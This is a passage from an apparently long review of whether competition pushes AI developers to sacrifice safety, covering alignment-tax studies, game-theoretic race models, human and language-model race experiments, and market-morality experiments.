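*The Alignment Veto* (2025) found a similar pattern in the cultural knowledge of 26 models. Safety training made most of them refuse sensitive questions more often, but did not reduce their accuracy on the questions they still answered. The alignment tax, meaning the performance lost to safety training, did not consistently rise or fall with model size and depended more on how developers trained the models.

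The same treatment can also reduce one model's performance far more than another's. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), stronger alignment made both a Llama model and a Qwen model more truthful, but it lowered the Llama model's score on school mathematics from 57 to 55 and the Qwen model's from 82 to 66. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the research, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

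These results weaken the premise for model training, where the performance lost to safety depends heavily on the method and can be small with a good one. They do not show that developers will accept a large loss when no better method exists. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal loss of ability from adding examples of well-behaved AI to a model's earliest training data, and predicts that developers will favour techniques that are easy to adopt and reduce capability little. The race argument likewise predicts that competition would spread the safeguards that reduce performance little and leave out those that reduce it a lot, however much good they might do.

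None of these studies measures the salaries, computing power and time that testing, security and delays use up, and benchmark scores do not capture them. The evidence is therefore strongest on refusals and weakest on the measures that seem most likely to slow a company down.

### Privacy, equality and leisure

Values other than safety need their own evidence of a trade-off with competitive performance. The past loss of a value counts as evidence only if people gave that value up to compete.

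Competition has not stopped leisure from growing. People in industrial countries work far fewer hours than they did in the nineteenth century, although companies and countries have competed throughout. As people grew richer, they took some of the gain as free time, and laws limited the working day. Leisure might have grown faster without competition. A company whose engineers work 70 hours a week may release a product before one whose engineers work 40, but exhaustion limits this advantage, as Alexander recognised. Some people who still work very long hours do so because they want the money or enjoy the job.

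Protecting privacy can help or hurt a company, depending on its customers. An AI developer that promises not to train on its users' conversations gives up useful data, but it may also win business from hospitals and law firms that otherwise wouldn't share their records. Consumers and governments can also sacrifice privacy for reasons other than competition. The best evidence that competition was responsible would therefore be a company or government that protected privacy until a rival appeared and then stopped.

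Whether equality makes a country less competitive depends largely on how the country pursues it. Taxing mobile companies may drive them abroad, but good schools for poor children may strengthen the economy by producing more skilled workers. Voters also sometimes choose lower taxes for reasons unrelated to foreign competition.

### How technology changes the trade-off

New technology can make a safeguard cheap enough that it no longer puts a company that adopts it at a disadvantage. Geiger reported that Ford charged $595 for inflatable seat belts on its Explorer but only $190 on the 2014 Fusion. According to WardsAuto, electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids, began as an option on luxury cars. US regulators now require it in all vehicles.

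Technology can also make safety more valuable to customers. Suppose an AI system follows its instructions correctly 99 per cent of the time. In a chatbot that answers single questions, the occasional mistake may be a minor nuisance. But an agent that must complete 100 steps, with the same chance of error at each, will finish only 37 per cent of the time. Raising its reliability at each step to 99.9 per cent would let it finish 90 per cent of the time. Work on reliability that once brought in few extra customers could then decide which product customers buy.

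Advances in technology can also make it harder for a company to compete while respecting privacy. When computers could not make sense of recorded conversations, a company lost little by deleting them. Now that AI can analyse them cheaply, deleting them may mean giving up something valuable.

Human oversight could likewise become a greater competitive disadvantage as AI systems get faster. If a system takes nine hours to do a job and a person takes one hour to check it, the check adds about 11 per cent to the total time. If a later system does the job in one hour, the same check doubles the total time, so a company that checked everything would take twice as long as a rival that checked nothing.

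## When does competition reward taking more risk?

Taking twice as long as a rival harms a company only if being faster would have gained it something. The race-to-the-bottom argument assumes this in its premises of rivalry and private gain. Economists and political scientists have built formal models to work out when the assumption is true. The models leave out most of what happens in a real industry, but they let researchers change one feature of a contest at a time.

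### Competitive pressure as a slope

In the discussion of his 2020 essay, Dafoe described *competitive pressure* as a slope, meaning how much a competitor's chance of winning rises when it invests slightly more in winning and its rivals' investment stays the same. Where the slope is flat, investing more gains the competitor nothing, however valuable the prize.

Imagine two companies competing for a market, where each month of head start doubles a company's odds of winning it. If they are level, gaining a month raises a company's chance from 50 to 67 per cent. A company six months ahead has a 98.5 per cent chance, and another month adds less than one percentage point. For a company six months behind, gaining a month raises the chance from 1.5 to 3 per cent. If a regulator awarded the market by drawing lots, gaining a month would not change either company's chance.

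Suppose the market is worth $10 billion, and skipping a month of tests costs a company $1 billion in expected accident losses. When the companies are level, skipping the month brings in about $1.7 billion in expected sales, so it is profitable. For a company six months ahead, it brings in only about $76 million, so the company should finish its tests. The prize and the trade-off between safety and speed are the same in both cases, so having a rival is not enough to make carelessness profitable. Dafoe expected that as pressure rises, some competitors will drop out and those that remain will put more into winning and less into everything else.

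### Does the harm have to fall on others?

The commenter who had raised the examples of cars and baby products blamed externalities alone, arguing that competition would not cause an undesirable loss of safety if an unsafe AI endangered only its developer and its customers. Dafoe accepted that externalities can make a race much worse, and mentioned the Cold War leaders who gambled with nuclear war because brinkmanship gave them an advantage. But he thought competitors could take extra risk even when each endangered only itself.

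In the original table for the two developers, each shortened testing programme took 3 points from both companies. Suppose instead that a company's accidents hurt only that company. If A alone shortens its tests, it gets 11 − 3 = 8 points and B gets 3. If both shorten, each gets 4. A still gains one point by shortening its tests, whatever B does. The dilemma therefore remains, but if both shorten, each company now ends up 3 points below the 7 it would get from full testing, instead of 6 points below.

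An externality remains because A's extra sales come from B, which economists call *business stealing*. Dafoe likewise observed that raising one competitor's chance of winning lowers another's, so competitors together invest more in winning than is good for them. The critic was therefore right that a race needs an externality, but it can be harm to a competitor rather than danger to bystanders. In the altered table, each company already pays for every accident it causes, so there is no accident externality for stricter liability to correct.

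The critic has a stronger case from the public's point of view, since customers may benefit from getting a product sooner. If only the developers and well-informed customers faced the danger, a race could be bad for the companies and good for everyone else, as a price war can be.

### How far rational competitors go

Dafoe's handbook chapter models states racing for powerful AI as bidders in an *all-pay auction*, in which everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. The bids stand for the risks that the states accept. The model shows how competitors can harm themselves by wasting resources. The chapter also applies the related war of attrition, in which rivals bear rising losses until one gives up.

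He reports that two players will bid, on average, a third of the prize's average value to them. The standard derivation assumes that both are rational and that each knows its own valuation but not its rival's. Suppose each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the rival bids half the square of its valuation. If a player with valuation *v* bids as if its valuation were *w*, it wins with probability *w* and pays *w*²/2. Its expected profit, *vw* − *w*²/2, is greatest when *w* equals *v*, so it should follow the same rule as its rival. The average bid is then 1/6, a third of the average valuation of 1/2.

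Dafoe expresses this as a risk of war. If winning would improve a leader's position as much as a nuclear war would worsen it, the leader should be willing to accept a 33 per cent chance of one. Since that figure is an average, the leaders who most want to win would accept a higher chance.

His other figure is that two players in a rent-seeking contest together spend half the value of the prize. In the usual version, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the prize is worth 100 and the rival spends 25, a player does best to spend 25 as well. Each player therefore spends a quarter of the prize's value, compared with a third in the auction. They spend less here because slightly outspending a rival raises the chance of winning only slightly, whereas in the auction it guarantees a win.

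Dafoe is somewhat reassured that rational actors in these models "don't race all the way to the bottom". But in the auction, this depends on the players not knowing each other's valuations. If both know that the prize is worth exactly 100 to each of them, then in equilibrium each bids a random amount between 0 and 100. On average they spend 100 in total, so neither can expect to gain anything. The auction also charges each player only for its own bid, whereas a nuclear war would harm both.

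Dafoe thinks a real race could be much worse than the models suggest. Leaders may be new to this kind of contest, and he repeats economists' joke that the quick way to raise $100 is to hold an all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids, for $10. Leaders may also be overconfident, or care about honour or the survival of their regime, and nobody has experience of the dangers. If each side believes it is the more careful one, each may respond to recklessness that the other does not see in itself. Dafoe does not estimate how much these factors would add to the risk, and some mistakes would reduce it, such as overrating the danger and stopping early.

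### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI, and several later papers extend or dispute the model. Each team has a *capability*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of *safety* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety is *s*, the AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

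A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. If enmity is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and if it is 0, the team does not care who wins. A high μ means skill usually matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose there are two teams, with μ at 2 and enmity at 1, and first that neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/2. Winning instead of losing is worth *s*, so the gain is *sε*/2. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those victories are now less safe, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. Since *s* cannot exceed 1, the gain never exceeds the loss. Both teams therefore choose full safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

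If each team learns only its own capability, a weak team knows it will rarely win, so it loses little by making those wins more dangerous. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2 and one with 1.6 chooses 0.8. Averaged over all possible draws of capability, the risk of disaster is 33 per cent.

When both capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the gap between the teams. Suppose the leader is 0.6 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.8. The other team could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.2, which would give it almost a 20 per cent chance of success instead of certain defeat. To prevent this, the leader must lower its safety level to 0.6, where its rival could overtake only by abandoning safety altogether. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the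 enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader still wins every time, so it gives up safety only to keep the position it already had. The average risk of disaster is now 42 per cent.

Information is dangerous here because it tells teams when cutting corners will pay. Uninformed teams have to weigh up an average race, in which it doesn't. The formulas give these risks of disaster, in per cent, for three sets of assumptions:

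| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 2, enmity 1 | Two teams, μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, μ = 2, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Its own capability | 33 | 56 | 67 |
| Everyone's capability | 42 | 42 | 67 |

In the middle column, publishing every team's capability is safer than letting each team know only its own. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, a larger field makes it less likely that a weak and reckless team will win.

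Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model, and a contract might lower it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied a pledge that the winner would give part of an enormous profit to good causes. If the companies valued those causes as much as their own victory, pledging half the prize would cut enmity from 1 to 0.5. This would reduce the risk from 42 to 23 per cent for two teams with public capabilities and μ at 2. The pledge would have no effect if the companies thought the causes worthless.

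### Luck, leads and laggards

In the preliminary draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) object to this model's assumptions that the slightest lead guarantees victory and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. They replace the first with a variable called *decisiveness*, which closely resembles Dafoe's slope because it measures how much a small lead improves a competitor's chances. For most settings, a more decisive race was at least as dangerous as a less decisive one.

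Public information was more dangerous than private information only when the race was highly decisive, with luck playing little part. When luck matters more, cutting corners brings a smaller advantage, and competitors who can see that they are far apart mostly stop doing it. Competitors who know only their own capability can't tell how close the race is, so they keep taking risks. Emery and colleagues also found that danger increases when the losers' systems can cause disasters too. Losers tend to be the weaker competitors, who cut more corners, and each side relies on the other to be careful.

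Emery and colleagues use the atomic bomb as their historical example. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some worry remained when the United States carried out the first test. Emery and colleagues attribute the decision to go ahead partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. But they also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear Germany would lose the war, which fear of a German bomb cannot explain.

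A race can become less dangerous when the laggard catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race between two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a safer but weaker version, or deploy a stronger version that is more likely to cause a shared disaster. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up. But a fairly capable laggard that dreads its rival's victory will gamble on a risky version, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. In that case, the danger falls if it catches up.

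A company that is far behind but could take the lead with one large gamble may have more reason to take a risk than a company in a close race. This qualifies the example of the company six months behind, which gained little by skipping one month of tests.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total danger, because a state may respond by deploying a powerful version it would otherwise have held back. Beyond a certain level of safety, this effect fades and further improvements reduce the danger.

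### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

In the models so far, the competitors want the technology to be developed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that companies may race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) even when they would be better off if nobody succeeded. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company in the model divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

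Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. Suppose a company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and winning as a gain of 40. If it stays out, its rivals still create a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, for an expected loss of 30. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 32 per cent, but the company also has a 17 per cent chance of winning safely, which is worth 6.8, so its expected loss falls to 25.2. It therefore joins, although it would have preferred that no company race.

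*Private gain* can therefore be true even if every participant regrets the contest. But the argument requires that the others will race regardless and that one more company adds little to the danger. If joining raised the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 40 per cent, the company in the example would do better to stay out.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the starker assumption that the shared catastrophe cancels out when each side decides whether to go first. If a rival will deploy a dangerous system tomorrow, and the danger is the same whoever deploys it, one's own decision affects only who gets the prize. But the danger would not cancel out if waiting made a safe system more likely.

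In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. According to UChicago Harris, it can also make AGI safer when there are few companies, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above the critical number of companies, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A policy of restricting computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded industry but increase it in a concentrated one.

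### When companies wait for each other

Competition can also make companies too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release an AI product immediately, or test it for one period and then decide whether to release it. The paper compares the companies' choices with those that would maximise their combined profits. A race to the bottom occurs when both release immediately although their combined profits would be higher if both waited.

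Suppose a safe product earns 1 in each period for a company that has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs it 1, and each product has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe. Immediate release by one company then loses 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1 on average in the first period. Suppose also that tests would reveal any fault, and that the two products are similar enough for both to be safe 33 per cent of the time. The decision then depends on how much of the market an early company keeps when its rival arrives:

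- If it keeps 90 per cent instead of half, its advantage is worth 0.4 × 0.33, or about 0.13. This outweighs the loss of 0.1, so both companies release immediately.
- If it keeps 70 per cent, the advantage is worth about 0.065. That is too little for a company releasing alone. But if both release, they split the market and each loses only 0.05, so each will release if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.
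- If it keeps 60 per cent, the advantage is worth about 0.03, and both companies wait.

A race is more likely when the companies use similar technology. If the two products' faults were unrelated, both would be safe only 20 per cent of the time. An early company would face a successful rival less often, so keeping 90 per cent of the market would be worth only 0.08.

When tests are poor, however, similarity can have the opposite effect. Each company can learn from the other's release whether its own product is safe, so each would rather let the other go first. They may release less, and later, than would maximize even their own combined profits.

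Suppose an accident costs as much as a safe product earns, the two periods count equally, and a company that releases early keeps 80 per cent of the market. The effect of competition then depends on the chance that a product is unsafe. Below 50 per cent, both companies would release immediately even if they coordinated, so competition is not the cause of the early release. Between 50 and about 62 per cent, a race to the bottom can occur. Between 62 and 73 per cent, the companies may release too little. Above 73 per cent, neither releases early, and competition makes no difference. These thresholds are high only because the assumed accident costs so little. If it cost nine times what a safe product earns, immediate release would lose money on average once the chance passed 10 per cent.

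The case for early release also assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm. After an irreversible disaster, nobody could use what they had learned from the release.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

These models mostly show the direction of each factor's effect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate the size. In the paper's model, three companies go through a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a fixed share of its computing power to making its models more capable and 5 per cent to safety research. Going faster leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate. A catastrophe at any of the companies destroys what all three hope to gain. If there is no catastrophe, each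 company keeps its business, and finishing early improves its chance of winning a large commercial prize.

When the companies race, they put half of their computing power into capability research. The period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they put only 0.06 per cent of their computing power into capability research, the period lasts 69 months and the risk is 6 per cent. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the period would last 30 months and the risk would be 47 per cent.

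To explain the difference, Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a company will accept it. He measures danger by cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Companies acting together would accept a month's delay if it lowered this total by 0.25 percentage points, which is enough to make up for getting their rewards later. A company acting alone bears a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so its threshold is three times as high, at 0.75 points. The chance of taking the prize from its two rivals adds another 7.5 points, which brings the racing threshold to about 8.3 points, or 33 times the joint one.

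The extra risk in Gan's model comes mostly from how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning. A one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a company a year ahead of two level rivals would win 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level. If the contest were half as sensitive to a head start, the companies would put 8 per cent of their computing power into capability research instead of 50, and the risk would be 49 per cent. If it were twice as sensitive, they would put in 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the risk would be 81 per cent. Adding companies also raises the risk and shortens the race. Two companies would take about 28 months, with a 53 per cent risk, while four would take less than 15 months, with an 81 per cent risk.

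Gan can also separate the effect of the contest from that of the externality, as the dispute between Dafoe and his critic requires. Turning the prize into a lottery removes the contest and lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction achieved by the common rule. But if each company first has to count all the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33 per cent with the prize unchanged, and removing the contest then accounts for only the last 39 per cent of the improvement. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to the prize.

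The contest accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in risk and the externality for 35 per cent, averaged over both orders. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent. So each side of the dispute was partly right, at least in this scenario. But Gan counts only the losses that companies impose on one another, while the critic was worried about harm to everyone else.

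The model's inputs are scenario assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, and chose the slope to produce that result. The 69 months is a result of the model, but the 18 months is an input, so the model is no evidence that real companies race this hard.

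No slope can reproduce the assumed race under any of these conditions:

- The takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months.
- The risk of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent.
- A year's pause for safety research would still leave the risk above about 49 per cent.
- More than about 79 per cent of the danger comes from having powerful models in use, and not from training stronger ones.

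A short takeoff does not undermine Gan's main conclusion. If he keeps the original slope, the companies race even harder, and removing the contest first still closes about 91 per cent of the gap in risk. The lower limit of 11.8 per cent on the risk is a more serious problem. Below that limit, impatience and the externality alone would push companies past the assumed speed, so the contest would not be needed to explain it. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were between 5 and 10 per cent, but argues that a model that assumes a full-speed takeoff should use a higher figure than a general forecast.

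He also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, that revenue from customers along the way does not affect the companies' choices, and that they never change their research shares, unlike the two firms in a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh. The common rule also leaves out what the public would gain from earlier AI or lose in a catastrophe, so the best pace for the three companies may not be the best for society.

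If only one company slowed to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk would fall to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for everyone would achieve. Extra safety work would also lose some of its effect, much as Stafford and colleagues found. If every company devoted 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, the racers would raise their capability research to 75 per cent, and the risk would still be 54 per cent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so for the same reason it would not slow the race in the model.

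If companies published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and the race would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that in practice companies publish late and incompletely, and that publication also helps foreign rivals.

### The assumption behind each result

| Source | Result | Assumption that drives it | What changes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafoe | Two bidders each risk a third of the prize's average value | Neither knows how much the other values the prize | If both know that it is worth the same to each, they use up its whole value between them |
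| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams that know nobody's capability are the safest | Teams that know nothing must plan for an average race, and the slightest lead wins | With more luck, public information is often safer than private |
| Emery and colleagues | More decisive races are usually more dangerous | Cutting corners improves the chance of winning | In a pure lottery, cutting corners brings no advantage |
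| Stafford and colleagues | A capable laggard can be more dangerous than a level rival | Enmity is high, and a risky version could still win | The laggard waits, and a close race is more dangerous |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Companies race for a prize with negative expected value | A catastrophe hits those who stay out as well | Staying out would protect a company, so it would have reason to leave |
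| Choi and colleagues | Companies release too early, too late or at the right time, depending on the danger | Early release wins market share and reveals faults, and companies can withdraw unsafe products | Without a first-mover advantage, rivals have less reason to hurry |
| Gan | A common rule stretches 18 months to 69 | Delay makes AI much safer, and a head start helps to win the prize | If safety research achieved nothing, even a common rule would not slow the companies |

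## Do people and firms cut corners when competition rises?

Formal models of races predict what competitors would do if they understood and followed their incentives. Real people may be more or less careful than the models predict. To find out, researchers have paid volunteers to compete in small contests and compared businesses that face many rivals with those that face few.

### A race for two players

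Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked online volunteers to play companies racing for "technological supremacy". In each round, paired players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

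Only winners, including joint winners, risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose in proportion to how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair. Over nine rounds, the average length the rules imply, a player could expect these points:

| Choices over nine rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
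|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At the two higher levels, this is a race to the bottom. A player can take the prize from a careful rival with a single Unsafe choice, at little risk, but if both players keep choosing Unsafe, they lose most of what they could have earned. At the lowest level, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so choosing Unsafe there is not a mistake.

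The main analysis covered the choices of 338 people from the second round onwards. They chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in their preregistered plan that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but participants were not. The researchers had also expected a general taste for risk to affect people's choices. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70, but this pick did not predict how they raced.

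The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. But this result came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their predictions had failed. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

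The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

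Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that people take more risks in a race than they would alone. Participants who took risks also endangered only themselves. People might be more careful if their choices could hurt others, or less careful if others bore most of the harm.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including both of the original researchers, gave the game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. In the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 per cent for three Gemini models.

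People differed from one another far more than repeated runs of the same model did. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play, about 87 per cent fell into 11 common patterns. People's sequences covered all 11, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, but it barely helped predict GPT-5-nano's moves.

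Instructions had a much larger effect than anything that happened in the race. The researchers added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, using one of six levels from very cautious to very bold. Changing the description from very cautious to very bold raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company delegated such decisions to an AI agent, its description of the job might therefore determine whether the agent competed recklessly or carefully.

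But the models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension thoroughly only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Adding competitors also had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano's Unsafe rate was 16 per cent with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, though the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

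### Markets and mice

Economists have argued for centuries about whether markets make people more or less moral. In 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested this with laboratory mice that were due to be killed. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that 124 people chose individually between saving a mouse and taking money, and 46 per cent accepted its death for €10 or less. Another 72 people bargained in pairs. The seller in each pair was entrusted with a mouse, which was killed if the two agreed how to divide €20. Among these sellers, 72 per cent accepted €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that market interaction tends to lower moral values.

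Their comparison changed two things at once, because the people deciding alone chose once and the traders bargained ten times. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the two. In their version, taking the money cancelled a donation that would have paid for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table gives the percentage of people who accepted 10 Swiss francs or less:

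| | One decision | Ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41 | 69 |
| Bargaining in a market | 42 | 75 |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right reproduces Falk and Szech's result. But the market made no difference to people who decided once, and the gap of five points among those who decided ten times could easily be chance. Part of the effect of repetition came from Falk and Szech's measure of morality, which Bartling and colleagues copied. The measure was the lowest price a person accepted in any round, so someone who decided ten times had ten opportunities to accept a low one. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, the figure was 57 per cent both with and without a market.

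Falk and Szech also found that prices fell when many buyers and sellers traded together. Matthias Sutter and colleagues later showed that prices in such markets depend mainly on the relative numbers of buyers and sellers, whether or not the trade hurts anyone, so a fall in price is poor evidence that traders have become less moral.

A later experiment tests something closer to the reasoning of an AI company that expects its rivals to go ahead anyway. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) let people make trades that earned them money but reduced donations for measles vaccines. When each trader could make only one trade per round, holding back usually prevented some harm, and 16 per cent of people tried to trade for a tiny profit. With a limit of three trades in a proportionally larger market, 32 per cent did. When any trader could serve the whole market,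 so that somebody else could always step in, 83 per cent did. People still thought the trades were about as inappropriate as under the lower limits.

Ordinary participants changed their own behaviour, as the incentive version predicts, because they thought restraint would achieve nothing. Selection might have produced the same result, since a few people without scruples could make nearly all the trades in an open market even if everyone else held back. To test this, Ziegler and colleagues filled some markets with people whose earlier choices had shown middling moral concern, and harmful trade was just as common. People also traded more after learning that traders in earlier sessions had been active.

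More responsible products can survive competition. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a market in which sellers could offer a cheap product that harmed a third party or a harmless one that cost more to make. The harmless product settled at about 45 per cent of sales, because buyers paid extra for it and sellers accepted a smaller profit. Standard theory had predicted that only the cheap one would sell.

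### Forty-five experiments on one question

Results that vary this much with the details of an experiment are hard to generalise. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked 45 research teams to design their own online tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour, then ran them all with 18,123 randomly assigned participants. In one test, people earned money for each puzzle they reported solving, and those in the competitive group earned a bonus for reporting more than a rival. In another, people competed for a £10 prize and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

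On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, with a pooled effect of −0.085 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.147 to −0.022). A person picked at random from the competitive group would behave better than one picked from the other group about 48 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if competition had no effect. In four designs, dropout rates differed between the two groups, which can distort the comparison. Allowing for this reduced the average effect to about −0.06.

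Results varied between the designs by much more than chance would explain. Eight showed at least suggestive evidence that competition made people behave worse, two showed that it made them behave better, and 35 showed no clear effect. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would worsen behaviour in about 70 per cent of such experiments and improve it in the rest. A new experiment could plausibly produce an effect anywhere from −0.48 to 0.31, so one striking result, such as that of the mouse experiment, is weak evidence about competition in general.

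The race argument applies only where giving up a value helps a competitor win. That was true of 26 of the 45 designs, including the puzzles but not the charity decision. Huber and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect was larger in those 26, but they had too few designs to rule out a difference.

Losing may lead people to cut corners more than competing itself does. One of the teams reported in The Conversation (2023) that people who lost its number-guessing contest became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners did not change. Nobody had yet replicated this result. It resembles the finding that players who fell behind took more risks, but neither result is strong enough to confirm the other.

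### Garages and hospitals

Most American states that test cars for exhaust emissions use private garages. The garages are supposed to fail cars that pollute too much, but the drivers who pay for the tests want to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

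This is an example of *private gain* in a real industry. The garage keeps a customer and the driver avoids a repair bill, while everyone else breathes the fumes. The study compares garages that already faced different amounts of competition, so other differences between their neighbourhoods could explain some of the leniency. But the lost customers suggest a plausible motive. Bennett and colleagues argue that the problem is worst where rules restrict price competition, because garages that cannot cut their prices can still attract customers with an easier test.

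English hospitals also compete without being able to cut prices, and there competition seems to have saved lives. From 2006, the National Health Service (NHS) paid a fixed price for each treatment to whichever hospital attracted the patient. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) compared how results changed at 162 hospitals, some with more potential competitors than others. At hospitals with more potential competitors, patients became less likely to die and went home sooner, at the same cost. Other economists estimated that deaths after heart attacks, which started at nearly 14 per cent, fell about 0.31 percentage points a year faster in areas one standard deviation more competitive. These comparisons assume that more and less competitive areas would otherwise have improved at the same pace.

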